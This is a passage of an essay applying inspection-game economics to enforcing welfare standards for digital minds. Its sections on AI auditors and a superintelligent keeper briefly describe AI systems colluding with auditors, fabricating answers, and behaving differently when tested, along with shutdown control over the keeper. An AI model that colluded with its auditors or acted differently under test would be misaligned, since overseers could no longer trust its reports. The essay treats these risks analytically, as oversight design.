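Requiring a second positive prevents more than eight false accusations per period and takes 114 extra tests, or about 14 for each accusation prevented. That seems worthwhile if an accusation can ruin a community. Requiring a third positive takes nearly 200 more tests and prevents less than one further false accusation. If the keeper required five positives, so few violators would fail all five tests that even constant inspection would not deter violations.

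Convicting on any positive result saves visits, which may suit an agency with few inspectors. Lin and colleagues use the same rule in their model of data deletion, where an AI operator that fails any one of several tests must pay a fine and correct the deletion. Such zero tolerance is hard to defend when a community could lose everything, but easier when the penalty is mild and the operator can easily correct the fault.

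The keeper could also leave the inspection rate at 18% and raise the penalty from 9 to 14.5. With two tests, this still deters mistreatment and leads to fewer than one false accusation every two periods. A somewhat harsher penalty can therefore be better for the innocent if it comes with a higher standard of proof.

These figures hold only if the second test is largely independent of the first. Suppose both rely partly on the same theory of suffering, so that the second test confirms 80% of correct alarms but also half of the false ones. The keeper then has to inspect 21.9% of the time, and 5.5 innocent communities per period still receive the penalty. It would be better to follow an automated test of a mind's behaviour by examining the records, since the two methods are likely to fail for different reasons.

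A false first alarm burdens a community even if the second test clears it. Under the two-test rule, about 14 compliant communities per period fail the first test, and 13 of them then pass the second. Stigler argues that a justice system should count the defence costs of people it acquits as its own, and should in principle reimburse them. If the keeper pays for confirmation tests and does not publish first alarms, most of the penalty will fall on communities that fail both tests.

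### Penalties that spare the victims

In Becker's model, society's loss from a punishment is b times the offender's loss. For a fine, b is about zero, because someone else receives the money. For prison, b is greater than 1, because society's loss includes both the prisoner's suffering and the money spent on guards and buildings. The higher b is, the milder the best punishment and the more effort should go into catching offenders.

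A fine on a community that runs digital minds may do much more harm than Becker's fines. For the community that saves $1 million a month by going below the floor, a $20 million penalty equals the cost of 20 months of decent treatment. If the community has to cut its budget to pay, the easiest thing to cut may be the computing time of the minds the penalty was supposed to protect. This could lead to a new violation, another fine and further cuts. A penalty that takes computing power directly would have the same problem.

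So the keeper should choose penalties by who bears them as well as by size. Becker's list of common punishments includes fines, restrictions on occupation, banishment and loss of citizenship. Similar penalties could apply to communities, and this is how they might compare:

| Penalty | What a violator loses | Danger to its digital minds | If the accusation was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiting a bond | money set aside in advance | low | the keeper can repay it |
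| Transfer of the minds to other care | their labour, or access to victims | moderate, since a move may disrupt their lives | hard to undo completely |
| Closer inspection | privacy, and some future gains from cheating | low | a nuisance that soon ends |
| Loss of membership | trade, allies and protection | high, unless the minds leave first | lasting damage |

A bond is money that a community deposits with a neutral party before it may run digital minds, and gets back when it stops running them. The community cannot hide or spend this money before inspectors arrive, though the bond does not make the community richer. Because the money is already outside the community's budget, forfeiting it takes nothing from what the minds need that month. The forfeited $20 million could then pay the extra cost of decent treatment for 20 months, wherever the minds live. The neutral party should not receive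 any of it, because it would then profit from accusations.

If the inspection rate is 10% a month and one positive test is enough to convict, the $1 million community has to post a bond of about $17 million. On average, false alarms would cost it $1 million a year even if it always complied. If conviction takes two positives, the bond rises to $27 million, but this average loss falls to about $81,000. A community that cannot raise the larger bond could post a smaller one and accept more inspections.

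Transferring the minds ends the mistreatment at once and also works against a community that no fine can deter. The transfer has to include every copy, and the community must not be able to replace them with new minds. Some minds may object because they have friends in the community or have learned to regard it as home, and transferring them against their will could itself harm them. Inspectors could ask the minds whether they want to move, but a mind whose operator has trained it to be loyal may not answer freely.

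Closer inspection has the advantage of burdening violators more than honest communities. Both lose some privacy and staff time, but violators also lose the chance to keep violating. That chance is valuable only if ordinary inspections fail to deter violations, however, so the threat of losing it cannot deter them either. Suppose inspectors have a 6% chance each month of catching a violation, and when they catch one, they take back that month's gain and then watch the community so closely that it has to comply for a year. If the community starts violating again after each year of compliance, it still keeps 55% of what it would gain if nobody ever inspected it. Closer inspection is a useful addition to a bond, and a community's past record may justify it, but it is a weak penalty alone.

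A community might lose far more by being expelled than by forfeiting any bond it could post. But expulsion would also put its minds beyond the keeper's reach, which is probably what the worst communities want. The keeper should expel a community only after moving the minds out, and only if it can stop the community from running new ones. Neighbours who trade with the community would suffer too, so they may resist an expulsion even when the evidence is strong.

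### Certainty and severity in practice

Becker's exchange assumes that offenders respond to the severity of punishment as much as to its likelihood. Research on crime suggests that most do not. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reports considerable evidence that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity, and argues that the relevant certainty is that of being caught. Durlauf and Nagin found little evidence that harsher punishment has a strong deterrent effect, but very substantial evidence that more certain punishment does.

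The speed of punishment may matter as well. In a literature review, Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Tyler also notes that people's estimates of the risk often, but not always, affect how frequently they break rules.

Becker knew that experienced judges put more weight on the certainty of punishment than on its severity. He explained this by supposing that offenders like risk, at least in the range of punishments they face. Like the risk-seeking community described earlier, such offenders mind less than other people do if a bad outcome gets worse. Becker cited studies of seven American felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the sentence. The same pattern could arise if offenders do not know the sentences or give little thought to distant years in prison, and these explanations have different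 implications for communities.

Becker describes unpremeditated crimes as relatively unresponsive to the size of punishments. A community that runs a data centre has probably planned what it does there, which suggests that it should respond to severity more than an impulsive individual would. The owner of a bond also loses all of it at once, whereas a prisoner serves a sentence over time. Even if a tenth year in prison adds little to the deterrent effect of the first nine, a $20 million bond could still deter better than a $10 million one.

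Other parts of the evidence probably do apply to communities. The people who make a community's decisions may misjudge the inspection rate, expect to leave office before the penalty falls, or be sure that they can outwit the inspectors. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* also reports that tougher sentences don't make offenders less likely to commit further crimes, and that prison may make them more likely to. Similarly, a fine that impoverishes a community could give it more reason to neglect its minds.

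For companies, there is at least a theoretical argument against extreme penalties. Prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake ordinary competition for a secret agreement on prices, so Block and Sidak argue in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence* that society should not rely on exorbitant penalties that it hardly ever imposes. Their argument is about the harm from mistakes, so it isn't evidence on whether firms respond to severity more than burglars do.

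Nobody has measured how communities would respond, so the keeper should not assume that a tenfold penalty can replace nine-tenths of its inspections. As a precaution, it can calculate the inspection rate as if losses beyond a certain size had no further effect. If it counts losses only up to 19 times the gain, it has to inspect about 9% of the time with one test, or 14% if it requires two positive results, however large the real penalty is.

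## Making the announced inspection rate believable

Every threshold so far depends on inspectors coming as often as the keeper announced. But as with the Munich ticket checks, a keeper that deters every violation can save money by cutting visits, and communities that foresee the cuts have a reason to break the rules.

*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) uses the Boeing 737 MAX to show how trust reduces oversight. From the early 2000s, the American aviation regulator saved money by increasingly letting manufacturers certify their own planes, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two 737 MAX planes then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation largely blamed insufficient oversight.

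### If the keeper decides afresh each time

Suppose the keeper promises nothing and decides in each period whether inspecting is worth the trouble. An inspection costs it c. Catching a violator is worth H, the difference to the keeper between a violation that it catches and one that it misses. If a share x of communities is violating, the keeper's average profit from an inspection is:

λxH − c

If x is above c/(λH), inspecting pays, so the keeper inspects everybody and communities stop violating. If x is below c/(λH), inspecting doesn't pay, so the keeper stops and communities start again. The only equilibrium is in between, with the keeper inspecting at the deterrence threshold q* and violations settling at:

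x* = c / (λH)

With c = 0.5, H = 10 and λ = 1, 5% of communities are violating at any time. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the keeper inspects 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 communities, 50 are violating and inspectors visit 100, catching five violators on average. The visits cost 50 and the catches are worth 50, so the keeper would do just as well by not inspecting.

### Binding the keeper to a rate

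Maschler's idea of announcing a random strategy in advance removes these violations without any extra visits. Von Stengel proves a general version of his result. To see how it works, suppose that a violation costs the keeper 20 if it goes unnoticed and 10 if inspectors catch it, so that H is still 10. The keeper's payoffs are:

| | Community complies | Community violates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper inspects | −0.5 | −10.5 |
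| Keeper does not inspect | 0 | −20 |

In the equilibrium without a commitment, the keeper loses 1 per community in each period, because 5% of communities each do 20 worth of damage when it doesn't inspect them. If the keeper commits to inspecting 10% of the time, a community is still indifferent between complying and violating. But the keeper loses only the cost of the visits, 0.05 on average, if the community complies, and 19.05 if it violates.

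Von Stengel shows that, in equilibrium, a community that is indifferent between complying and violating will comply. If it violated, the keeper could announce a rate slightly above 10%, at which complying is strictly better. The model therefore has a single solution, in which the keeper commits to exactly the threshold and every community complies.

The keeper makes 100 visits per 1,000 communities whether or not it commits itself, but commitment reduces the number of communities that violate from 50 to none. The communities' average payoff is the same in both cases. Avenhaus and Okada reach the same conclusion for inspections that sometimes raise false alarms, provided the announced procedure is plausible and some reasonable assumptions hold. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a textbook on verification, points out that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases.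 A model with a committed inspector fits that fact better than one in which somebody is always cheating.

Once every community complies, each visit costs the keeper 0.5 and brings no benefit, so the keeper would save money by cancelling it. Announcing the inspection rate does not remove this incentive, so something else has to prevent the keeper from going back on the announcement.

### When larger penalties only reduce inspections

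Without a commitment, raising the penalty may not reduce mistreatment. The formula for x* contains the cost of an inspection, the value of a catch and the detection rate, but not the penalty f. The political scientist George Tsebelis reached the same conclusion about policing in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). If the penalty goes up, the police patrol less because fewer patrols are enough to leave offenders indifferent, and the amount of crime stays the same.

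In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), Tsebelis traced the usual view to a mistake he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, but someone deciding whether to speed cannot treat the chance of meeting the police that way, because the police respond to how many people speed. Becker's offender does treat the probability as given, comparing it with a fixed sentence. *Penalty and Crime* (1993) reports the same result for two richer models, one in which each side lacks information about the other and one with more than two strategies.

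A higher penalty would leave mistreated minds worse off. If the keeper raises the penalty from 9 to 99, inspections fall from 10% to 1%, and 50 communities in 1,000 still violate. Inspectors would then take an average of 100 periods, instead of ten, to catch a community that never stops.

The claim depends on H staying the same when f changes. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector earns the fine when he catches somebody and suffers a loss equal to the violator's gain when he doesn't. A catch is then worth g + f, and violations settle at c/(λ(g + f)). For g = 1 this is the same 5% when the penalty is 9, but only 0.5% when it is 99:

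| | Penalty of 9 | Penalty of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | 10% | 1% |
| Violations if a catch is always worth 10 | 5% | 5% |
| Violations if a catch is worth g + f | 5% | 0.5% |
| Violations if the keeper commits to slightly more than this rate | 0% | 0% |

*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) makes a similar objection about tax evasion, calling Tsebelis's result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. This is plainly right for a tax office, since fines are revenue. A keeper may be closer to Tsebelis's case. If forfeited bonds pay for the victims' care, a larger penalty does not make catching a violator more valuable to the keeper. Harsher penalties can then replace some inspections, as Becker proposed, only if the keeper has committed itself to an inspection rate.

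Rewards for good behaviour depend even more on commitment. According to *Encouraging compliance* (2014), standard theory predicts that bonuses for compliant people encourage violations. For example, suppose the keeper itself pays a bonus of 0.5 to every community that passes an inspection. Inspecting an honest community now costs 1 instead of 0.5, so the keeper is less keen to inspect, and violations rise from 5% to 9.5%. If the keeper is committed, the same bonus encourages compliance and lowers the threshold from 10% to 9.5%.

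### What people do in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) tested the paradox on 196 people, and *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) tried to explain the results with simulations. Participants at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them potential thieves and half inspectors for 30 rounds, regrouping them each round. A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one person and received 10 if that person had stolen.

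The punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the others. One experiment started with the low punishment and the other with the high one. Thieves kept what they stole even when caught, so theory predicts inspection rates of 5/6 and 5/25. The predicted theft rate is the inspection cost divided by the reward, or 50%, under both punishments. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds, with the experiment that began with the low punishment first:

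| | Punishment of 6 | Punishment of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, observed | 54–66% and 64–72% | 33–46% and 44–52% |
| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, observed | 48–56% and 54–64% | 31–40% and 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when the punishment went up, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was much smaller than the theory implies. Theft also fell, and this effect was stronger. In Rauhut and Junker's simulations, agents that responded perfectly to their own experience reproduced the theoretical rates on average, though with large swings. Agents whose decisions were about half random behaved much like the participants. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because people are not fully rational.

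Rauhut later varied the inspectors' reward instead. In theory, a larger reward should reduce theft without changing the number of inspections. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015) reports that among 200 participants, theft fell but inspections also increased. In all of these experiments, people responded to both their own incentives and the other side's.

Relying on this for digital minds would be rash. The participants had at most about half an hour of practice and a few euros at stake, whereas a community deciding whether to run an illegal data centre can hire analysts or ask an AI system to calculate the keeper's incentives. Large penalties may then have effects closer to Tsebelis's prediction than to the Leipzig results.

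### Rewarding inspectors for what they find

Paying inspectors for catches looks like an easy way to keep them working, since it raises H. Whether it helps depends on who sets the inspection rate. Suppose that communities differ in how much they would gain, so that all of them violate if nobody inspects, none violate at an inspection rate of 20%, and the share falls in a straight line between the two. Every violation costs the inspector 1, whether or not he catches it, and every visit costs 0.5. His detection rate is perfect, and he receives a bonus for each catch. Violations then settle at:

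| | Bonus of 4 | Bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector who decides visit by visit | 12.5% | 5% |
| Inspector who chooses a rate and commits to it | 0% | 27.5% |

An inspector who thinks only about the next visit treats the number of violators as given, so a larger bonus makes him inspect more, which reduces violations. An inspector who commits to a rate knows that violators respond to it. With the larger bonus, he chooses 14.5% instead of 20% so that some violators are left to catch. If he did not mind violations at all, he would choose an even lower rate.

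Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studies one inspector who faces a changing population of would-be criminals, each of whom thinks only of the present. An inspector who looks ahead does as well without a binding commitment to an inspection rate as he would with one, which is encouraging for a keeper that expects to be in office for a long time. But he can do well without stopping crime, and in a working paper with the same title, Andreozzi (2008) finds that an inspector who looks ahead may tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one.

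A keeper can avoid the problem by having one body set the inspection rate and other people carry out the inspections. The body that sets the rate earns nothing when inspectors find mistreatment. The inspectors may receive bonuses, because they cannot change the rate.

Bonuses also tempt inspectors to accuse the innocent. The obvious remedy is to penalize false accusations, but this makes inspectors more reluctant to inspect, so violations rise. If an inspector in the original example decides visit by visit whether to inspect, loses 20 for each false accusation, and makes one on 5% of his visits to compliant communities, the violation rate settles at 13.6% instead of 5%.

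*How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) models police who may arrest the wrong person, and finds this trade-off only above a certain level of accountability. Below that level, officers have so little to fear that they investigate carelessly, and holding them more accountable reduces both crime and false convictions. Careless inspectors weaken deterrence in the same way, since they raise α without raising λ.

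The incentives are similar when the inspector is a program. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one AI model to solve problems and another to audit its answers. In their equilibrium, the share of bad answers depends on the auditor's rewards and costs, and a heavier penalty for the solver reduces auditing but not the share of bad answers. They therefore add a controller that keeps adjusting both models' rewards during training. In experiments with a small language model, this cut fabricated answers on programming tasks by up to 52%. A keeper could adjust its inspectors' pay in a similar way, though a community has more opportunity than the solver to predict what the controller will do next.

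### Proving that the draw was honest

Von Stengel imagines an inspector who commits himself by letting a roulette wheel decide whether he inspects, with a probability others can verify. Wagner and Knoepfle explain why others have to see the wheel. If an inspector only claims to choose at random and then doesn't inspect, nobody can tell whether he was lazy or the draw came out that way, so nobody can hold him to his promise.

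In their model, the inspector cannot prove that his visits are random, and the best he can do is inspect on fixed dates. If he misses one, the inspected party notices and stops complying, so he turns up to protect his reputation for vigilance. This works because failures in the model last long enough for a later inspector to see them. A keeper that nobody trusts could therefore use fixed dates if it had reliable records that let a later inspector see past failures. Without such records, it needs random visits and some proof that they are random.

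Ordinary cryptography can supply the proof. Suppose the keeper has promised to visit each of 1,000 communities with a probability of 10% a month:

1. Before the month begins, the keeper picks a secret number and publishes a fingerprint of it. Nobody can work out the number from the fingerprint, but anyone can later check that the two match.
2. The communities then generate a public random number together. Each of them seals a number of its own, all of them open their numbers at once, and a published formula combines them. If even one community chose at random and kept its number to itself, nobody could have predicted the result.
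3. Another published formula turns the secret number, the public number and a community's name into a result from 0 to 999. The keeper visits every community whose result is below 100.
4. At the end of the month the keeper reveals its secret number, and anybody can recalculate which communities it should have visited.

The keeper cannot rig the draw because it fixed its secret before the public number existed, and not knowing that secret keeps communities from predicting the draw. A community colluding with the keeper could refuse to reveal its number when it disliked the result, so it should lose a deposit if it refuses. A keeper that refuses to reveal its secret should be treated as having skipped every visit.

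This procedure cannot prevent leaks, because the keeper of the secret knows the list as soon as the public number appears and could warn friends. Drawing a new public number every day, for one day's visits, would shorten the warning, but an hour would still be plenty of time to swap or delete a mind. Splitting the secret among several officials, who combine their parts only when the inspectors are ready to leave, would help more.

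A simpler safeguard is to publish how many visits took place. One community can learn very little from its own experience. At 10% a month, it would have to go 44 months without a visit before the chance of such a long gap under a working keeper fell below 1%. That slow build-up of doubt undermined deterrence in Lukyanov's model of silent auditors. But if all 1,000 communities report their visits, they can expect about 100 a month, and a working keeper has less than one chance in 1,000 of making 70 or fewer. A keeper that secretly halved its rate would almost certainly make 70 or fewer in the first month and be detected. The communities should count the visits themselves, so that the keeper cannot invent any.

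Whoever oversees the inspectors should count their visits, not their catches. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) studies an authority that sees only how many offenders its agent has detected. The same number of detections can come from a lot of monitoring and little crime, or from little monitoring and a lot of crime. In the example where violations fall in a straight line as inspections rise, inspection rates of 19% and 1% both produce 9.5 catches per 1,000 communities, though 50 communities violate at the higher rate and 950 at the lower. An inspector who dislikes work and is paid by the catch will choose the lower rate. Another version of the paper, *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, concludes that there are many levels of monitoring, particularly high ones, that the authority cannot get its agent to carry out even with unlimited money for rewards. The proportion of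 crimes solved is no better as a measure, since *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* shows that it can rise together with crime.

### Reputation and delegation

Once others can see whether the keeper makes the visits it announced, it has a reputation to lose. In the earlier example, cancelling all the visits to 1,000 communities saves 50 a period. If the communities notice and go back to behaving as if there were no commitment, the keeper loses 1,000 a period instead of 50. Even if they take ten periods to notice, the 500 saved by then is less than the extra 950 lost in the next period alone. If they never notice, the keeper can save the 50 every period, so reputation restrains it only to the extent that the published counts reveal missed visits. Reputation also does little to restrain a director who will retire before anyone finds out.

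Catching offenders also builds a reputation for enforcement. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) starts from the finding that offending falls for a while after the authorities publicize a success. The paper's explanation is that enforcement is expensive to start, because the authority must first hire specialists and do research. Offenders who hear of a catch know that the authority has already done this. A keeper that deters almost everybody will have few catches to publicize, so its credibility shouldn't depend on them.

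The keeper can also bind itself by employing inspectors on long contracts, so that it has already paid most of the cost of a visit when it decides whether to make one. If this cuts the remaining cost from 0.5 to 0.05, violations settle at 0.5% instead of 5%, even without any promise. This lasts only while the keeper has nothing else for the inspectors to do, so their contracts should forbid other work.

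The keeper can also delegate inspections to someone more motivated to carry them out. An organisation founded to protect digital minds might value catching a violation at 50, compared with the keeper's 10, which would reduce violations to 1%. Its enthusiasm could also lead it to see abuse where there is none, so it should collect evidence and let others decide whether a violation occurred.

Paying inspectors by the visit is less risky. If a visit costs an inspector 0.5 and the keeper pays him 0.6 for each visit on the list, he will make them all, however well communities behave. Wagner and Knoepfle mention a similar arrangement among the methods authorities use in practice. One institution plans the inspections and another carries them out, or inspectors draw samples and publish records that outsiders can verify. But an inspector paid by the visit still has no reason to look carefully once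 he arrives.

### Lazy and bribed inspectors

A lazy inspector can visit, check nothing and report that all is well. If violations are rare, his report will nearly always be correct, and counting his visits won't expose him. The economist David Rahman proposed a solution in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). An employer occasionally tells a worker in secret to shirk, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. Because the monitor can't tell arranged shirking from real shirking, he has to watch all the time.

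For digital minds, the keeper would plant violations in a few communities and see whether the inspectors find them. The formula for x* gives the share of sites that need plants. If an inspector earns 10 for a catch and a careful search costs 0.5, the inspector will search carefully only if the chance of a violation is at least 5%. Without plants, this would require real mistreatment at 5% of the sites. If the keeper plants violations at 5% of the sites, the inspector will search carefully even when every real community complies. If the reward for finding a plant is 50, planting violations at 1% of the sites is enough.

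The planted victim must not be able to suffer, or the test would itself violate the floor. Defining the floor by forbidden acts helps here too, because the keeper can plant forged records of such acts or carry them out on a program that nobody believes has experiences. Inspectors must not be able to tell that the victim is planted, and the host community must not tell them. Because a host could be tempted to sell this information, keepers should change hosts often and pay them only if the inspectors behave as though they had not been warned.

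Bribery is harder to stop, because the inspector and the community both gain from it. A violator that would lose a gain of 1 and pay a penalty of 9 if reported will pay up to 10 for the inspector's silence. If the penalty is 99, it will pay up to 100. Raising the penalty makes it more expensive to keep inspectors honest, which is another reason not to rely on enormous penalties. Agarwal and colleagues recall that Becker and Stigler wanted to reward enforcers so well that they would not profit from collusion. But a reward of 100 for each violation caught would strongly tempt inspectors to invent violations.

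The keeper can instead recheck a random sample of the visits. Suppose it repeats 10% of them, always finds what the first inspector concealed, and fines him 100 each time. Staying silent then loses him 10 on average, which equals the largest bribe that the violator facing a penalty of 9 would offer. The records have to survive until the second visit, or the community will remove the evidence in between.

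Planted violations also make it risky for inspectors to take bribes. Suppose 1% of sites contain a planted violation and 0.1% contain a real one. An inspector who finds mistreatment has then found a planted violation ten times out of eleven, and any bribe he is offered in those cases is a trap. This protection gets stronger as real violations become rarer.

The best evidence that such measures work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with 473 plants and the state's environmental regulator. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Suspiciously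 many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The regulator chose half of the plants at random, assigned their auditors at random, and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

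The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. It does show that who pays the inspector can determine whether an inspection is reliable, and that polluters respond when inspectors report honestly. The experiment's rules would be easy to copy. Every community would pay into a common fund, and the public draw would assign the inspectors, so no community would know in advance whom to bribe.

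### A superintelligent keeper

Some of these difficulties would shrink if the keeper were an AI system far more capable than any human. Its inspections might take very few resources, in which case it would need little commitment. If the resources needed for a visit were 0.0005 instead of 0.5, violations would settle at one community in 20,000 even if the keeper had promised nothing. The keeper would not get bored, and it would have no use for most of what a community could offer as a bribe. It might also be able to commit in a way people cannot, by publishing the program that decides when it inspects.

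Reading the published program is useful only if the keeper actually runs it, and communities would have to examine the keeper's hardware to find out. The program that schedules visits can be short and easy to understand, but the system that judges what the inspectors find cannot be, and it might pass every test while behaving differently at other times. Planting violations to test the keeper works less well if the keeper can recognise them. Several AI systems could check each other, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that an AI auditor may collude with the system it audits, and two auditors might collude with each other.

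Communities would do better to rely on checks that don't require them to understand the keeper. They can verify the public draw with simple arithmetic and count the visits themselves. Human inspectors can also revisit a small random sample of sites with the original records and see whether they reach the same verdict as the keeper. If the keeper makes 1,000 visits and inspectors repeat 30 of them, they have a 95% chance of catching a keeper that misreports one visit in ten, provided they can recognise the misreports. They are much less likely to catch a keeper that lies only about a single favoured community.

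None of this restrains a keeper with nothing to lose. A human agency fears for its budget and reputation, but a superintelligent one that controls its own hardware may need neither. The communities would have to keep some control over it, for instance by running its computers in several places and requiring most of the hosts to agree every year before it can continue. The decision to switch it off should not depend on evidence that only the keeper can provide.

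## Dividing inspections among communities

Suppose the keeper is responsible for 1,000 identical communities, each of which complies only if it faces at least a 10% chance of inspection per period. Deterring all of them would take 100 inspections per period, but the keeper can carry out only 30. If it chooses 30 communities at random from all 1,000, each faces a 3% chance of inspection, and all of them violate. If it instead names 300 communities in advance and chooses only from those, each of the 300 faces a 10% chance and complies. The other 700 know they won't be inspected and violate, as they would have anyway.

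### Naming a group to watch

The second plan is unfair, but it protects the minds in 300 communities with visits that would otherwise deter nobody. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, worked out when such a plan is best. In their introductory example, the police can check 50 of 100 citizens. Half of the citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. Half have brown eyes and half have blue, and eye colour has nothing to do with crime. If the police choose at random, the crime rate is 50%. If they announce that they will check everybody with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, the rate falls to 25%.

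In general, the best way to divide inspections depends on how the share of violators falls as the inspection rate rises. If each increase in the rate prevents fewer violations than the one before, the keeper should inspect every community at the same rate. If violations hardly fall until the rate reaches some level and then drop sharply, as they do with identical communities, the keeper should concentrate inspections on some communities. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the keeper never needs more than two groups, each inspected at its own rate.

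The lower group does not have to be exempt. Suppose that half of the 1,000 communities comply at a rate of 2% and half only at 10%, and that the keeper cannot tell which are which:

| How the keeper uses 30 visits | Communities that violate |
|---|---|
| 3% for everyone | 500 |
| 10% for 300 communities, none for 700 | 700 |
| 10% for 125 communities, 2% for 875 | 438 |

Inspecting every community at a rate of 2% takes 20 visits and deters the half of communities that are easy to deter. The keeper gets the most from the other ten visits by raising the rate to 10% for a small group. If it later hires more inspectors, it should enlarge this group and keep both rates the same. Each additional visit lets it add 12.5 communities to the group, which prevents about six violations.

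Communities have to know which group they are in. If the keeper picked its 300 in secret, each of the 1,000 would estimate its risk at 3% and violate. Eeckhout and colleagues analysed records from the Belgian police, who announced in advance which stretches of motorway they would check for speeding. The study's estimates suggested that enforcement was close to the right level, because the value of the lives saved by a little more of it would roughly equal the cost.

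The theory also assumes that people cannot easily change groups, as is true of groups defined by eye colour. But a community in the watched group could send its minds to an exempt community within minutes and have them mistreated there. Anyone founding a community to be cruel would also try to get it onto the exempt list. Rotating the list would not help much, since communities could wait for their turn to be exempt. A keeper with too few inspectors should therefore name a group only as an emergency measure, and choose the communities with the most minds.

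### Long visits or many short ones

The keeper also has to decide how much effort to put into each visit. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, study an inspector with fixed resources and two inspectees. If each added unit of effort raises the chance of finding a violation by more than the one before, the inspector should pick one inspectee at random and put all the effort there. If each added unit raises it by less, the inspector should divide the effort between them. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a later extension to any number of inspectees.

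Suppose inspectors have ten days to divide between two communities. If ten days in one community are certain to reveal a violation but five days have only a 25% chance of revealing it, the inspectors should toss a coin and spend all ten days in the community it picks. A violator in either community then has a 50% chance of being caught. If five days have a 71% chance of revealing a violation, the inspectors should spend five days in each. Unlike in a crackdown, the communities don't need to know the result of the coin toss.

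Checking a random sample of minds has diminishing returns, since each further check is less likely to be the first to find a victim. This favours short visits to many communities. But inspectors who arrive at an unfamiliar data centre may need days to understand the system before they can check anything, which favours longer visits to fewer communities. Suppose they need three days to learn the system and then have a 20% chance of finding a violation on each further day. Seven-day visits would then detect the most violators per day of work, and each would have a 59% chance of catching a violator. Standard record formats would shorten the time needed to learn each system and let the same staff visit more communities.

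### Communities with a record

The keeper could watch communities that have already broken the rules instead of naming a group arbitrarily. The economist Winston Harrington proposed such a scheme in 1988 to explain why firms mostly obeyed environmental laws even though inspectors seldom came and fines were small. If inspectors catch a firm in the ordinary group breaking the rules, it moves to a target group with more inspections and larger fines. It returns to the ordinary group, or has a chance to, once inspectors find it complying.

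*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) gives a numerical example. Firms in the ordinary group face a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the target group face a 50% chance and a fine of 300. Complying costs 200 per period. The expected fine in the target group is only 150, so a firm there that looked only one period ahead would violate. But if a firm that is inspected and found complying has a 90% chance of returning to the ordinary group, a target-group firm that looks further ahead will comply, even at a cost of about 350.

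Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derived the version that needs the fewest inspections. The regulator moves firms into the target group at random, inspects only firms in that group, and releases a firm as soon as an inspection finds it complying. This would let the keeper get more compliance from the same 30 visits. If communities care about the future as much as the present, the keeper can hold 548 of the 1,000 in the target group at any time, and each of those 548 will comply with only a 5.5% chance of a visit.

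A community in the target group can keep violating and stay in the group indefinitely. It then gains 1 per period, except that whenever inspectors come it loses that gain and incurs a penalty of 9, so it averages 0.45 per period. Or it can comply until the keeper releases it, then violate freely until the keeper draws it again. This gains it 1 in 45% of periods, which is the same average, so a slightly higher inspection rate makes complying the better choice. If communities value each period 10% less than the one before, the scheme keeps about 428 of them compliant, still well above the 300 in the named group.

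However, communities are rewarded for compliance with a period in which they can ignore the welfare floor. At any time, 452 communities are mistreating their minds with no risk of a visit. That may be tolerable when the harm is a factory's waste water, but it fails to protect the minds living in those communities during that period.

Friesen also shows that Harrington's scheme has no advantage if the regulator wants everyone to comply all the time. A community that would comply in both groups loses nothing by being moved to the target group, so the threat of a move does not lower the inspection rate needed in the ordinary group.

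That changes if close inspection is unpleasant even for compliant communities. Suppose a compliant community loses 0.2 per period in staff time and privacy while under close inspection, which lasts for 25 periods. Being caught then means an extra loss of 5. If inspectors make no mistakes, the threshold in the ordinary group falls from 10% to 6.7%, and the target group stays empty because nobody violates the rules.

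False alarms can cancel this saving. If inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of the compliant communities they visit, the threat lowers the threshold from 10.5% to 7.0%, or from 105 visits per period to 70. But about 80 compliant communities will be in the target group at any time, and if inspectors visit those half of the time, the total returns to about 104. Requiring a second, independent positive test before moving a community would shrink the target group to about four. Cason and Gangadharan mention an earlier model with a third group that firms never leave. Adding this group could dramatically reduce violations, but if there are any false alarms, every firm eventually ends up in it.

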